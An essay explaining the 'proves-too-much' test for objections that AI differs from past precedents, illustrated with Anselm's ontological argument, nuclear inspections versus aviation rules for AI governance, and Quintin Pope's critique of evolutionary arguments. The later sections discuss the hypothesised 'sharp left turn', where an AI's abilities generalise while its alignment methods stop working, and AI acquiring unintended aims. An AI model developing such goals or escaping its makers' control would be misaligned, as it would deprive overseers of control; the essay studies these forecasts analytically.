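# The Proves-Too-Much Test for Objections That AI Is Different

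## Arguments from past cases, and what it means to prove too much

The proves-too-much test is a consistency check for arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Because AI has a short history, people who try to predict its course often reason from other cases, such as human evolution, the spread of electricity, the control of nuclear weapons, or the conduct of large companies. A past or familiar case from which someone draws a conclusion about AI is a precedent. A disanalogy objection is the reply that a precedent has no bearing on AI because AI differs from it in some particular respect. To run the test, one applies that difference evenly to every other precedent, including the objector's own precedent, meaning the past case on which the objector relies. If the difference would rule that case out too, the objection is flawed, though people disagree about how.

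### The form of an argument from precedent

Some economists expect AI to raise productivity slowly, because factories had electric motors for decades before output per worker rose much. Some AI researchers expect a trained system to end up with aims its makers never intended, because natural selection favoured whatever left more surviving offspring and nonetheless produced people who use contraception. These conclusions have little to do with each other, but the reasoning has the same shape:

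1. The precedent had a certain outcome.
2. AI resembles the precedent in the respects that matter for that outcome.
3. So one should expect the same outcome, or something like it, from AI.

Philosophers treat this as a kind of argument by analogy. In the standard version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), two cases are alike in certain known respects and one has a further feature, so we infer that the other has that feature too, or a similar one. The similarities don't guarantee the conclusion, and their support for it can be strong or very weak. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to think them inhabited. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds with a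 structure like morphine's, and noticed that one of them made the tails of mice curl into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that the compound might share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Both men cited real similarities, but Reid gave no reason to think that having a moon has anything to do with supporting life, whereas a drug with a structure like morphine's and one of its odder effects might well share its other effects. Reid's argument is weak at step 2, in the words "that matter".

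Anyone who argues from a precedent already accepts that the two cases differ in some ways. John Maynard Keynes, in his work on probability, called the known similarities between two cases the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of arguments by analogy, the conclusion is plausible because of certain similarities and despite certain differences.

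A critic can resist such an argument by disputing the history (perhaps electricity brought benefits sooner than is usually thought), or by setting the precedent aside and looking for direct evidence from observations and experiments on AI systems themselves. Someone who raises a disanalogy objection instead denies the resemblance in step 2. Differences are easy to find, because any two things differ in countless ways. Comparing them makes some differences even easier to notice. The psychologist Dedre Gentner reports in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* (2025) that once people have lined up two cases, differences between parts that play the same role in each tend to "pop out".

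Courts have long had to decide which differences between cases matter, and one series of British cases includes an objection that succeeded. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords found a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The court argued that the manufacturer owed reasonable care because carelessness could foreseeably cause harm and the consumer had no chance to examine the product first. By analogy, a later court let people recover damages from an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. The principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and even knew of its defects. That difference mattered because the lack of any chance to inspect was part of the reason for liability. The objection that a crane is not a drink would have proved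 too much, since the same reasoning would have defeated the claim over the lift.

### Proving too much

An argument proves too much when its reasoning would also establish something that the person using it rejects. Suppose a father forbids his daughter to cycle to school because cyclists sometimes have accidents. Pedestrians and people in cars have accidents too, so by the same reasoning she could never leave the house, which he does not believe. By pointing this out, the daughter shows that the reason he gave cannot be his whole reason, though she does not show that cycling is safe. He may well be able to add what is missing, for example that the road is narrow and lorries use it.

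The best-known historical example is a proof of God's existence that Anselm, later archbishop of Canterbury, offered in the eleventh century. It starts only from the idea of God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived. Anselm argued that even a person who denies God understands those words, so the being exists at least in that person's understanding. Existing in reality as well is greater than existing in the understanding alone. So if the being existed only in the understanding, we could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the definition. The being must therefore exist in reality.

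Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, answered Anselm in *In Behalf of the Fool* with the example of a lost island said to be richer and more excellent than every other land. Anyone who hears the description understands it, so the island exists in the understanding. But existing in reality as well is more excellent, so if the island did not exist, any real country would surpass it. By Anselm's reasoning, the island must therefore exist. Gaunilo thought it would be foolish to offer this proof in earnest or to accept it.

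Anselm rejected the parallel. He replied that his reasoning fit only the being than which nothing greater can be conceived, and he promised to give the lost island to anyone who found something else it fit. He argued that anything in one place and not in another can be conceived to be nowhere, and that this is true of any island but not of the greatest conceivable being. Whether or not it saves the proof, his reply is a fairly good disanalogy objection because it ties the difference to the point at issue, which is whether the thing could fail to exist.

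People who make the charge can mean quite different things by it. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *On Proving Too Much*, separates three readings:

- Grant that Anselm's argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The island argument has the same form and is valid too. Its conclusion is false, so one of its premises is false, and so is one of Anselm's.
- Grant instead that the premises are true. Then the form of the argument must be at fault.
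- Take the argument to offer only inconclusive support. The parallel then shows that the support falls short, because equally good support exists for something implausible.

The step from the island's premises to Anselm's is less secure than Mizrahi suggests. A false premise about islands discredits a premise about God only if the two must be true or false together, and Anselm denied that they must. Still, the reading on which an argument that proves too much has a false premise suits disanalogy objections well, because they usually rely on an unstated premise that a case which differs from AI in the named respect can teach us nothing about AI. An objector cannot consistently hold this premise while citing a precedent that differs from AI in the same respect.

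### History of the idea

Mizrahi notes that philosophers have written very little about the charge of proving too much, and most of what he found dates from the nineteenth century. An 1879 philosophy textbook he quotes repeats what was apparently already a maxim: "he that proves too much, proves nothing". Richard Whately, an English churchman and logician, had defined the phrase decades earlier in his *Elements of Rhetoric*, first published in 1828. He held that an argument proves too much when it leads to the intended conclusion and also to another that is plainly inadmissible. His example was the claim by George Campbell, a writer on rhetoric, that every correct syllogism assumes what it sets out to prove. Whately observed that if Campbell were right, the same complaint would apply to all reasoning.

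Whately also discussed a use of the method close to the test for AI arguments. Bishop Joseph Butler, defending religion in the eighteenth century, had argued that certain objections to religion, if admissible, must apply equally to the constitution and course of nature. His opponents could not welcome that conclusion, since many of them took nature to be God's work. Whately tried something similar in an anonymous pamphlet, applying the kind of doubts that sceptics raised about scripture to the accepted accounts of Napoleon. The method appealed to him partly because an audience could follow it. It is hard to explain to someone untrained in logic why an inference fails, but that person can see that a matching inference ends in absurdity.

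Henry Coppée, an American professor who listed Whately among his sources, included a short section on arguments that prove too much in his own *Elements of Rhetoric*. Later writers usually date the book to 1850, although its preface is from March 1859. In his example, someone reports that a master beat a slave to death and argues that a system which allows this is evil. Coppée replied that husbands have also beaten wives to death, and fathers children, so by the same reasoning one would have to object to marriage and parenthood. He granted that every human system has its evils, but objected that invalid arguments injure the cause they are meant to support.

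Scott Alexander's *Proving Too Much* (2013), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, brought the phrase to a new readership with a strong interest in AI. His example is the argument that nobody can be an atheist because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. By that reasoning, nobody could disbelieve in Bigfoot either. Alexander valued the technique for its speed. Finding the faulty premise in a subtle moral argument may take hours of work on what it means to will something, or what we owe to people who do not yet exist. In one case, he came up with a parallel argument that had an absurd conclusion in about five seconds. When a reader asked how this could be both a fallacy and a sound technique, he answered that the fallacy is having an argument that proves too much and the technique is pointing it out.

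One of his readers complained that the tactic can embarrass an opponent over loose wording without any effort to understand the point. Another replied to the example of slavery and marriage that treating a person as an object is the purpose of slavery but an abuse of marriage. If that is right, Coppée's parallel fails where he most needed it to hold, and the person arguing against slavery had only left out part of the case. A charge of proving too much rests on an analogy between two arguments, so, like any analogy, it can be challenged by pointing out a relevant difference between them.

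### Fully general counterarguments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, described a related problem in his April 2007 essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*. He worried that people who learn about errors in human thinking use that knowledge against whatever they already dislike. He recalled telling an acquaintance about one such error, the habit clever people have of arguing away unwelcome evidence. The next time Yudkowsky said something the man did not like, the man accused him of being a sophisticated arguer, without identifying a flaw in what he had said. Yudkowsky called this a fully general counterargument. The LessWrong entry *Fully general counterargument* defines the term as an argument that can discount any conclusion the arguer does not like. Such an argument is harmful because the person using it never has to change a belief in response to new evidence.

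The same man had earlier learned that experts are overconfident. Soon afterwards he said that they could not be trusted, and that he preferred to assume things would go on as they had in the past. He then made a complicated extrapolation of his own, which was open to all the same doubts. The proves-too-much test is meant for cases much like this one, in which a person dismisses other people's forecasts on a general ground but exempts the past record he favours.

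The two ideas are still distinct. A "fully general counterargument" is a reply that can be made to any claim, such as "you are only saying that because you are biased". An argument "proves too much" when it has an unwelcome consequence, and such an argument may be quite narrow. The one about God and Bigfoot applies only to things whose existence nobody can disprove, so it is useless against a forecast of next year's wheat harvest. The remark "AI is unlike anything that came before" is fully general with respect to precedents because it applies equally well to all of them. An objection that cites a definite difference may leave many precedents usable and still prove too much, if it also rules out the objector's own precedent.

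### Natural selection, gradient descent and agents

Two disanalogy objections are especially common: that AI is trained, not evolved, and that past technologies were not agents. Both need a little background.

Natural selection spreads heritable traits that lead to more surviving offspring. Individuals in a population vary, partly because their genomes differ, and genomes that build bodies and brains better at leaving surviving offspring become more common over the generations. Nobody chooses the direction, and the variations arise regardless of whether they will help. Each brain also learns from experience, but these changes within one lifetime are separate from the changes in the genome. Darwin used the work of breeders as a precedent for natural selection. In an 1860 letter quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that this analogy, together with what was known of the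 struggle for existence and of variation, made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree". He thought the real test was how many facts the hypothesis could explain.

Engineers use gradient descent to train neural networks, the mathematical systems behind most current AI. A network's output for any input depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers choose a measure of error, which for a language model in its first stage of training is large when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next in a text. A computer then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error and how steeply, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces it. Training repeats this step a great many times. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error, ∇L is the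 list of slopes and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. People who treat evolution as a precedent for AI rely on its similarity to gradient descent: both favour whatever scores well, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. Their critics reply that gradient descent, unlike natural selection, calculates which way to change and alters a single network directly.

An agent here means something that pursues a goal by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. A person is an agent, and so is an AI system that is told to repair a program, reads the code, makes a change, runs the tests and tries something else if one fails, without anyone directing each step. Many such systems consist of a language model with access to tools such as a web browser or a command line. When people object that past technologies were not agents, they are contrasting these systems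 with things like an electric motor, which chooses nothing and has no goal beyond the use people make of it.

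## How to run the test, step by step

A disanalogy objection is usually one short sentence, such as "AI is software" or "past technologies were not agents". Running the test mostly means writing down the objection's unstated premise and applying it to cases the objector was not thinking about.

### The procedure

1. Name the question at issue. "Is AI like nuclear technology?" is too vague to test. "Could an outside body make AI companies keep to agreed limits?" is better.
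2. State the difference, in the objector's own words if possible.
3. Write out the general rule the objection needs. It has the form "any case that differs from AI in this way tells us nothing about this question".
4. List the precedents in play: the rival precedent, which the objector wants to dismiss, the objector's own, and any others that people cite.
5. Apply the rule to each of them.
6. Read off the result. The objection fails if its rule excludes the objector's own precedent along with the rival.

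At step 3, objectors may reply that they meant only one precedent, not a general rule. But it is hard to see how a difference could be a reason in one case only. Govier (1985), in *Logical Analogies*, points out that arguments depend on general connections. If they didn't, showing that the same connection fails in a parallel case would not reveal a flaw. If we should ignore nuclear inspections because uranium is not software, we should also ignore aviation because an airliner is not software, unless the objector can name something else that separates the two cases.

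Writing the rule out also has a practical benefit, which André Juthe describes in *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (2008). People who dislike a comparison can always answer "that's not the same thing", but they find this harder once they have to say which features they think matter. Juthe adds, though, that two sides rarely agree on the wording of an abstract principle, and that people often argue so loosely that they have not settled what their own argument is. A critic who writes the rule alone can easily make it sillier than anything the objector believes, so it is safer to show the objector a draft.

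The objector's own precedent for step 4 can be hard to find. Someone who says that society has always adapted to new technology is relying on electricity, railways and other technologies without naming them. Someone who recommends a policy usually has in mind a place where it worked. But an objector who relies only on experiments with AI systems has no such precedent, so their rule may be too broad without contradicting anything they believe.

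It also helps to list separately any precedents that people usually lump together. "Nuclear arms control", for instance, covers several different arrangements. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), about 300 stations monitor for nuclear tests, including by sampling the air for particles from them. Under other treaties, states declared how many weapons they had and where, and checked each other's declarations with satellites and on-site inspections. A difference between AI and nuclear technology might make one of these a poor model for AI without affecting the other.

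### An example: nuclear inspections and aviation rules

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to civil nuclear sites, such as power plants and research reactors, to check that countries without nuclear weapons are not moving material into weapons programmes. Afina and Lewis (2023) note in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, have both proposed a similar agency for AI. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also presents how the IAEA verifies compliance as a possible model.

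An objector might reply that we can't learn anything from nuclear inspections because AI is software, and that governments should copy the safety rules for civil aviation instead. The question is whether an outside body could make AI companies keep to agreed limits. The objector's rule is that we can't learn anything about that question from a case about something other than software.

| Precedent | Is it about software? | Result under "AI is software" |
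|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspections (the rival) | No | Excluded |
| Aviation safety rules (the objector's own) | No | Excluded |
| Approval of new medicines | No | Excluded |
| Efforts to stop software piracy | Yes | Kept |

The objection fails because its rule excludes aviation for the same reason it excludes nuclear inspections. That leaves only software piracy, and the objector didn't want to base the argument on decades of illegal copying.

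### The logic of the test

Let D(x) mean that case x differs from AI in the named respect, and let N(x) mean that we can learn nothing from x about the question at issue. Let o be the objector's own precedent.

1. ∀x (D(x) → N(x)): every case that differs from AI in this respect tells us nothing. This is the general rule.
2. D(o): the objector's own precedent differs from AI in this respect.
3. N(o): so it tells us nothing. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
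4. ¬N(o): but the objector relies on it, and so believes that it does tell us something.

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other, so nobody can consistently hold lines 1, 2 and 4 together. This is an argument by contradiction, which assumes a claim and shows that it leads to something impossible. In a typical mathematical proof of this kind, only one assumption is in doubt, so the contradiction refutes it. Here the contradiction shows only that at least one of the three lines is false, so the objector can give up any of them.

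The contradiction also depends on what the objector believes. Line 4 is included only because this objector favours aviation rules, and someone who thinks aviation is an equally useless guide can hold the general rule without contradiction. Juthe makes the same point about parallel arguments in a debate, whose force depends on what the other side already accepts.

If the objector gives up line 1, only its negation follows, ∃x (D(x) ∧ ¬N(x)), which means that we can still learn something from at least one case that differs from AI in this respect. That case may be aviation. Nuclear inspections may still be useless as a guide, and the reason may even have something to do with software. So failing the test shows that the stated reason is too broad, but not that the difference is irrelevant, let alone that the rival precedent is a good one.

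Govier gives an example with the same structure from a dispute about drugs. Norman Podhoretz had argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases, because almost all heroin addicts had started with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that almost all of them had started by drinking water. That is a good reply to Podhoretz's reason, but it leaves open whether marijuana leads to heroin. Podhoretz could have looked for a better reason by comparing heroin use among people who had and had not smoked marijuana. Nobody could make the same comparison for water, because everyone drinks it.

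### Four replies to a failed test

An objector whose rule excludes everything, or at least too much, has four ways to respond.

The simplest response is to withdraw the objection. Nuclear inspections then carry whatever weight they had before, and the objector can still attack them on other grounds, for example by arguing that they worked badly. That would be hard to argue here, because even Afina and Lewis, who oppose the nuclear model for AI, rate the IAEA's record very highly, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the main exception.

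The objector might instead deny line 2 and argue that aviation does not differ from AI in this respect. A modern airliner depends on a lot of software, and regulators examine it before they let the aircraft carry passengers. This is a fair point, but nuclear power plants use software too. If containing some software is enough to restore the comparison between aviation and AI, it is enough to restore the rival comparison with nuclear inspections. The objector needs a feature that aviation shares with AI and that nuclear inspections lack.

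The objector can also consistently give up line 4 and accept that no precedent counts, including aviation. They must then argue for aviation-style rules from direct evidence about AI, or stop recommending them. Some people believe that no precedent should count, but I doubt that many who remark in passing that AI is software mean to go that far.

The most useful reply is usually to narrow the rule by explaining the causal link between the difference and the outcome in the precedent. Courts do something similar when they "distinguish" a precedent, declining to follow it because the new case differs. If any difference were enough, a court would never have to follow a precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes two limits on the practice: the new ruling must keep the factors that mattered in the earlier one, and it must still support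 the earlier result. Suppose a trustee wrongly gave away trust property, and a court ordered the recipient, who had paid nothing, to return it. A later court may let a different recipient keep such property because she had already relied on it, perhaps as security for a loan. That ruling narrows the rule but leaves the earlier decision standing.

In the same way, a narrowed objection has to exclude the rival without excluding the objector's own precedent. That is not enough, however, because an arbitrary rule can do both. The IAEA is based in Vienna, and the UN's aviation agency is based in Montreal. A rule that dismissed every agency based in Vienna would exclude nuclear inspections and spare aviation, but nobody should take it seriously. Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, insist that a dissimilarity is a disanalogy only if it matters to the argument. They discuss a father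 who gives pocket money to one young son and so, it seems, should give some to the other. That argument assumes that other things are equal, so it may fail if the other boy has been naughty, but not because his hair is a different colour.

### Running the test again with a narrower reason

Suppose the objector now says that software is a problem because people can copy it without trace. As it stands, this does not help. Neither an airliner nor uranium can be copied that way, so the rule again excludes both aviation and uranium. The objector still has to explain what copying has to do with inspections.

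Nuclear weapons require special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which Afina and Lewis explain leave distinctive traces that inspectors can measure. Inspectors can therefore keep accounts of the material and check whether any is missing. They also wipe surfaces at a site and send the samples to a laboratory. According to Georgia Tech, analysts can tell how far someone has enriched uranium from a particle smaller than a speck of dust. Copying the file that contains an AI model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing from the inventory, and the copying leaves no particles for inspectors to collect.

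The narrowed rule is that if oversight in a precedent worked by tracking something nobody could copy without leaving a trace, we can learn nothing from that precedent about overseeing AI.

| Precedent | How oversight works | Does it rely on tracking something uncopyable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspections | Inspectors account for material and look for traces of it | Yes | Excluded |
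| Aviation safety rules | Manufacturers and airlines need a regulator's approval | No | Kept |
| Approval of new medicines | Companies need a regulator's approval to sell a drug | No | Kept |
| Efforts to stop software piracy | Owners look for unlicensed copies and sue | No | Kept |

This time the objection passes. Airlines would still need permission to carry passengers even if someone found a way to copy aircraft for nothing.

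Published versions of the objection often include a cause. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, mention that trained models are software, but they rely more on an argument about supply. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without them, and they argue that AI has no such ingredient. Their preferred models include the US Food and Drug Administration and the UN agencies for aviation and telecommunications. None of these works by withholding a scarce material, so the argument doesn't rule them out.

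Horowitz and Kahn also object that AI is a general-purpose technology and nuclear technology is not. This objection would fail on its own, because aircraft and medicines are not general-purpose technologies either, but it is stronger in combination with their other reasons. They argue that a country's position changes at once when it gets its first nuclear weapon, however crude, whereas AI brings advantages gradually, as engines and electricity did. Civil aircraft also seem to bring advantages gradually. On this view, nuclear technology differs from AI in three respects, while aviation differs in only one. A critic who tested the reasons one at a time would miss this. When someone offers several differences together, the rule at step 3 should contain all of them.

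People still raise the objection, and not always so carefully. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), a Russian news report from October, the political scientist Vadim Kozyulin calls an IAEA for AI unlikely because verification is practically impossible. His reasons include the number of users, the speed at which the technology spreads, the possible secrecy of advanced work, and AI's often having both civil and military uses. The number of users clearly affects whether inspectors could cope. The last two reasons fail at step 2 because they are not differences. Nuclear technology also has civil and military uses, and the IAEA's inspectors look for secret weapons programmes.

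### A difference can matter for one question and not another

The answer to "Could an outside body make AI companies keep to agreed limits?" depends on what is being limited. If the limit is on who may possess a certain model, inspectors would have to find hidden copies, and the ease of copying is a serious problem. If the limit is on how many advanced chips a company may run in one data centre, inspectors would have to count chips, which can't be copied like files. The nuclear precedent is therefore relevant to a limit on chips, and the objection about copying barely weakens it.

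Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, took this approach much further. Krawec observes that people often dismiss the idea of an IAEA for AI by citing general differences in technology, enforceability or the role of states. She went through 24 of the agency's verification tools and asked what an AI version of each might look like. Many depend on measuring nuclear material, but several do not. For example, the agency collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts in a database, and analysts check them by hand. Krawec considers an AI version highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without the consent of any company or government. The agency also requires states to list the nuclear material at a facility item by item, and the AI counterpart would be a list of the hardware in a data centre.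 She considers this much less feasible, but only because no international body has the power to demand such lists, a reason unrelated to copying.

Horowitz and Kahn doubt that controls on chips would achieve much. They cite large-scale smuggling of chips to China, and they expect that other countries will learn to make advanced chips and that better algorithms will reduce the need for them. Each reason needs to be tested separately. People also smuggle medicines, but few would conclude that drug approval is pointless. Horowitz and Kahn could reasonably narrow this objection too, by replying that drug approval still protects most patients when a few illegal pills get through, whereas a ban on some dangerous kind of AI might fail if a single smuggled shipment were enough to build it.

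Aviation is a weaker precedent for some of these questions than our imagined objector supposed. Aviation regulators deal with companies that come to them for approval, and they have little practice searching for hidden airliners. Their experience may be a good guide to checking an AI product before its release but a poor guide to catching a secret project. An objector who rejects nuclear inspections because they could not find hidden copies, and then recommends aviation rules because they make products safe, is judging the two precedents on different questions. The grid would then show a difference between them that comes only from the change of question.

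### A version in degrees

So far, a precedent has either counted or not. Most people would rather say that a difference weakens a precedent than that it makes it worthless, and a little arithmetic can represent this. Let p be the rate at which the outcome occurred in the precedent, and let r be the chance that whatever caused the outcome there also operates in AI. Let b be the starting estimate, meaning what one would have guessed before hearing of any precedent. Then:

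estimate = r × p + (1 − r) × b

We use the precedent's rate if the cause operates in AI, and go back to the starting estimate if it doesn't. The formula weights each case by its probability. The all-or-nothing rule is the special case r = 0.

All the numbers here are invented. Two people are estimating the chance that an AI company will break a safety agreement in a given year without anyone finding out. Both start from 10%. One cites software piracy, where the rate is 60%, and the other cites aviation, where it is 2%. With r = 0.5 for both precedents, piracy gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%, and aviation gives 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%.

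The person who prefers aviation now objects that AI changes far faster than anything regulators have handled, and so lowers r for piracy to 0.1, which reduces the piracy estimate to 15%. But aircraft also changed more slowly than AI, so the same objection lowers r for aviation to 0.1, which raises the aviation estimate to 9.2%.

| | From piracy (60%) | From aviation (2%) | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
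| r = 0.5 for both | 35% | 6% | 20.5% |
| r = 0.1 for both | 15% | 9.2% | 12.1% |
| r = 0.1 for piracy, 0.5 for aviation | 15% | 6% | 10.5% |
| r = 0 for piracy, 0.5 for aviation | 10% | 6% | 8% |

An even discount pulls both estimates towards the starting figure. The gap between them is always 58 × r percentage points, so it shrinks from 29 points to 5.8. The estimate from aviation goes up because aviation was a reassuring precedent, and doubting it gives us more reason to worry. This may surprise people who find "AI is different" reassuring.

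If the objector discounts only the rival, the alarming estimate drops to 15%, the reassuring one stays at 6%, and the average falls to 10.5%. If the objector dismisses piracy entirely but leaves aviation alone, the average is 8%, below where both people started. With these numbers, an even discount cannot bring the average below 10%, because the average would be 10% + 21 × r percentage points. A simple average is a crude way to combine two precedents, but it makes the bias easy to see.

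Scott Alexander described this kind of unevenness in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). He imagined the philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief in the Old West who tells the ranchers who catch him that nothing remains the same thing over time, so the cattle can't still be theirs. But when he wants his money back from the bank, he accepts the ordinary view that things do remain the same. Alexander objected only to people who apply a strict standard when it suits them, not to those who apply it to everything.

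The two values of r can differ if there is a reason for the gap. Someone might argue that cheap copying explains most piracy and clearly operates in AI, and set r at 0.9 for piracy. The same person might think that aviation has a good record because passengers would refuse to board an unsafe aircraft, see little sign of that among AI users, and set r at 0.2 for aviation. The estimates would then be 55% and 8.4%. Someone else might defend a low r for piracy and a high one for aviation, but they would also have to argue from causes. The speed of AI progress could not justify the gap, because it applies to both cases.

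The formula is often wrong when the precedent's cause is absent, because it just gives back the starting estimate. For example, if secret copying were the main way for a company to break the agreement unnoticed, then learning that AI models were impossible to copy should push the estimate well below 10%.

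## The view that a difference counts when it removes the cause

If AI lacks whatever produced the outcome in a precedent, the precedent gives no reason to expect that outcome from AI. Many people who argue about precedents therefore look for a causal difference, one that removes or changes what produced the outcome. They give little weight to a bare difference, one offered without a reason why it should change the conclusion. "AI is software" was a bare difference until our imagined objector explained how copying would defeat inspectors. On this view, an objector who fails the proves-too-much test has usually offered only a bare difference. An objector who finds a causal difference may dismiss that precedent completely and still rely on others.

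The fullest defence of this view concerns the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become general while the methods that kept it well-behaved stop working. People who expect such a moment often cite human evolution. Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains slowly, and then human abilities advanced rapidly in a period too short for much genetic change. If training an AI resembles evolution, something inside the AI might also start to learn much faster than the training process. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) replied that the human jump had a cause that AI development lacks.

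### What was peculiar about human evolution

An octopus may become very good at catching crabs, but it dies at about the time its eggs hatch, so its young have to learn to hunt for themselves. Pope describes most animal life roughly this way. The members of each generation learn all their lives, and everything they learned is lost when they die. Natural selection only slightly shifts the mix of genes in the species, so the next generation starts from almost the same point as the last.

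People also die, but they pass some of what they have learned to the next generation through culture. This matters because brains learn much faster than genomes change. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. If only 1 part in 10,000 of this learning survives in the culture, that is still about 120,000 updates per generation, so he concludes that cultural change is roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic change.

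The calculation is rough because it assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection across a whole species. Pope thinks this assumption probably favors selection, but nobody knows how to measure the two against each other. Still, even if culture kept only 1 part in 10 million of what people learn, it would be about 120 times faster than selection.

On this account, brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, and individuals were already learning very quickly. This had little lasting effect because nearly everything they learned was lost when they died. Culture then preserved more of that learning, so the jump did not require a sudden improvement in brains.

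AI developers don't waste learning on anything like this scale. What a network learns through gradient descent stays in its parameters. Developers do sometimes run a slower process around the training, such as an automated search for better network designs, but they use most of their computing power to train one large model. Pope cites OpenAI's work on GPT-4, in which engineers predicted some aspects of its performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. He doubts that all the preliminary tuning used as much computation as the final training run. He also cites a research method that used 10 to 40 times more computation for its fast inner process than for its slow outer one. Researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

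Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which looks a little like a generation dying. But each leading model uses several times more computation than the one before. If the factor were four, all the earlier models together would have used only a third as much computation as the newest one. Recovering that earlier computation would help, but it would not make learning 100,000 times faster.

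### Landmines for hubcaps

Pope illustrates the point with an imaginary car maker called EVO-Inc. Other engineers are trying to build cars that can carry heavy loads, and someone warns them that their cars may start to explode because some of EVO-Inc.'s did. The engineers find that EVO-Inc. is run by "insane space clowns" who fitted armed landmines in place of hubcaps. Other car makers can avoid the problem by not fitting landmines, and they have no reason to suspect that cars in general tend to explode.

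They might even do harm by copying the lesson too closely. An engineer who studied the wreckage of EVO-Inc.'s cars might conclude that fast-moving metal fragments are a serious danger in a crash, and put armour between the driver and the wheels. That would not stop an ordinary fuel tank from catching fire.

Pope argues that an AI would take a sharp left turn for the same reasons as in human evolution only if its developer built a separate learner inside it, with a training goal that didn't refer to what the developer wanted. The developer would also have to give the inner learner billions of times more learning than the outer process and never intervene. That would be a bad plan even for someone who cared only about making the AI more capable.

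He concludes that if we understand what caused the human jump, and that cause is absent from AI development, we should not cite evolution at all when forecasting how fast AI will progress, even as an illustration.

This reasoning passes the proves-too-much test fairly easily. Pope considers learning within a human lifetime more informative about AI than evolution, although he calls that a very low bar. The objection that AI is not alive would rule out both comparisons. Pope's objection rules out only evolution, because most of what each organism learned was lost when it died, so he can still use what psychologists and neuroscientists know about individual brains. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless found the standard unusually strict. Pope replied that for most pairs of facts in the world, we can learn nothing about one from the other.

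### The rule in terms of probability

The rule follows from the ordinary mathematics of evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis only if we would expect it more when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Let G be the hypothesis that some general cause tends to produce sharp left turns in any process of this kind, including AI training. Let H be the fact that human abilities jumped. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence,

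P(G given H) = P(G) × P(H given G) / [P(G) × P(H given G) + P(not G) × P(H given not G)]

People who cite evolution as a warning assume that H would be almost certain if G were true and very unlikely otherwise. Pope's account of culture implies that H would be almost certain either way, because a billionfold difference in the number of learning steps was enough to produce the jump without a general cause.

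Suppose someone initially gives G a probability of 10% and thinks H would be certain if G were true. Their probability for G after taking H into account then depends only on how likely the human jump would have been without a general cause.

| Chance of the human jump if there is no general cause | Probability of a general cause after learning of the jump |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 18% |
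| 80% | 12% |
| 100% | 10% |

The first row is close to the view of those who cite evolution as a warning, and the last is Pope's. In the last row the probability neither rises nor falls, so someone who has other reasons to expect a sharp left turn can keep them.

Pope accepts that the two processes share some causes. For instance, more learning steps generally lead to more progress. This cause produced a leap in human evolution because culture suddenly put vastly more learning to use. In AI development, the amount of computation grows from one model to the next, so the same cause suggests that the present trend will continue. A defender of a precedent therefore needs a shared cause that can also produce the same outcome in AI.

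### How much anyone knows about the rise of culture

Everything here depends on the claim that we know why human abilities jumped. Critics with an interest in evolutionary history doubt that we do.

They point out that many animals already pass on more than their genes. Parents teach by example, mothers influence their young through hormones before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain behave this way, which seems like a lot of neurons for copying others. If passing on learning was so valuable and animals already had the means, it is odd that so much of the benefit went unused until humans.

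Perhaps something else changed first, and passing on more knowledge became worthwhile only afterwards. Ideas and practices may have begun to spread from person to person faster than they died out. Culture could then have evolved by itself, leading to the use of fire, symbolic language and the division of labour. The important event would have been the start of a second evolutionary process, rather than an increase in how much each child could learn from its parents.

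Modern people are unusually good at absorbing knowledge from others, but some ten thousand generations of living with culture may have made us that way. Our ability today therefore doesn't show that our ancestors had it before they had culture, just as the harmlessness of chihuahuas doesn't show that their wolf ancestors had a hidden capacity for it.

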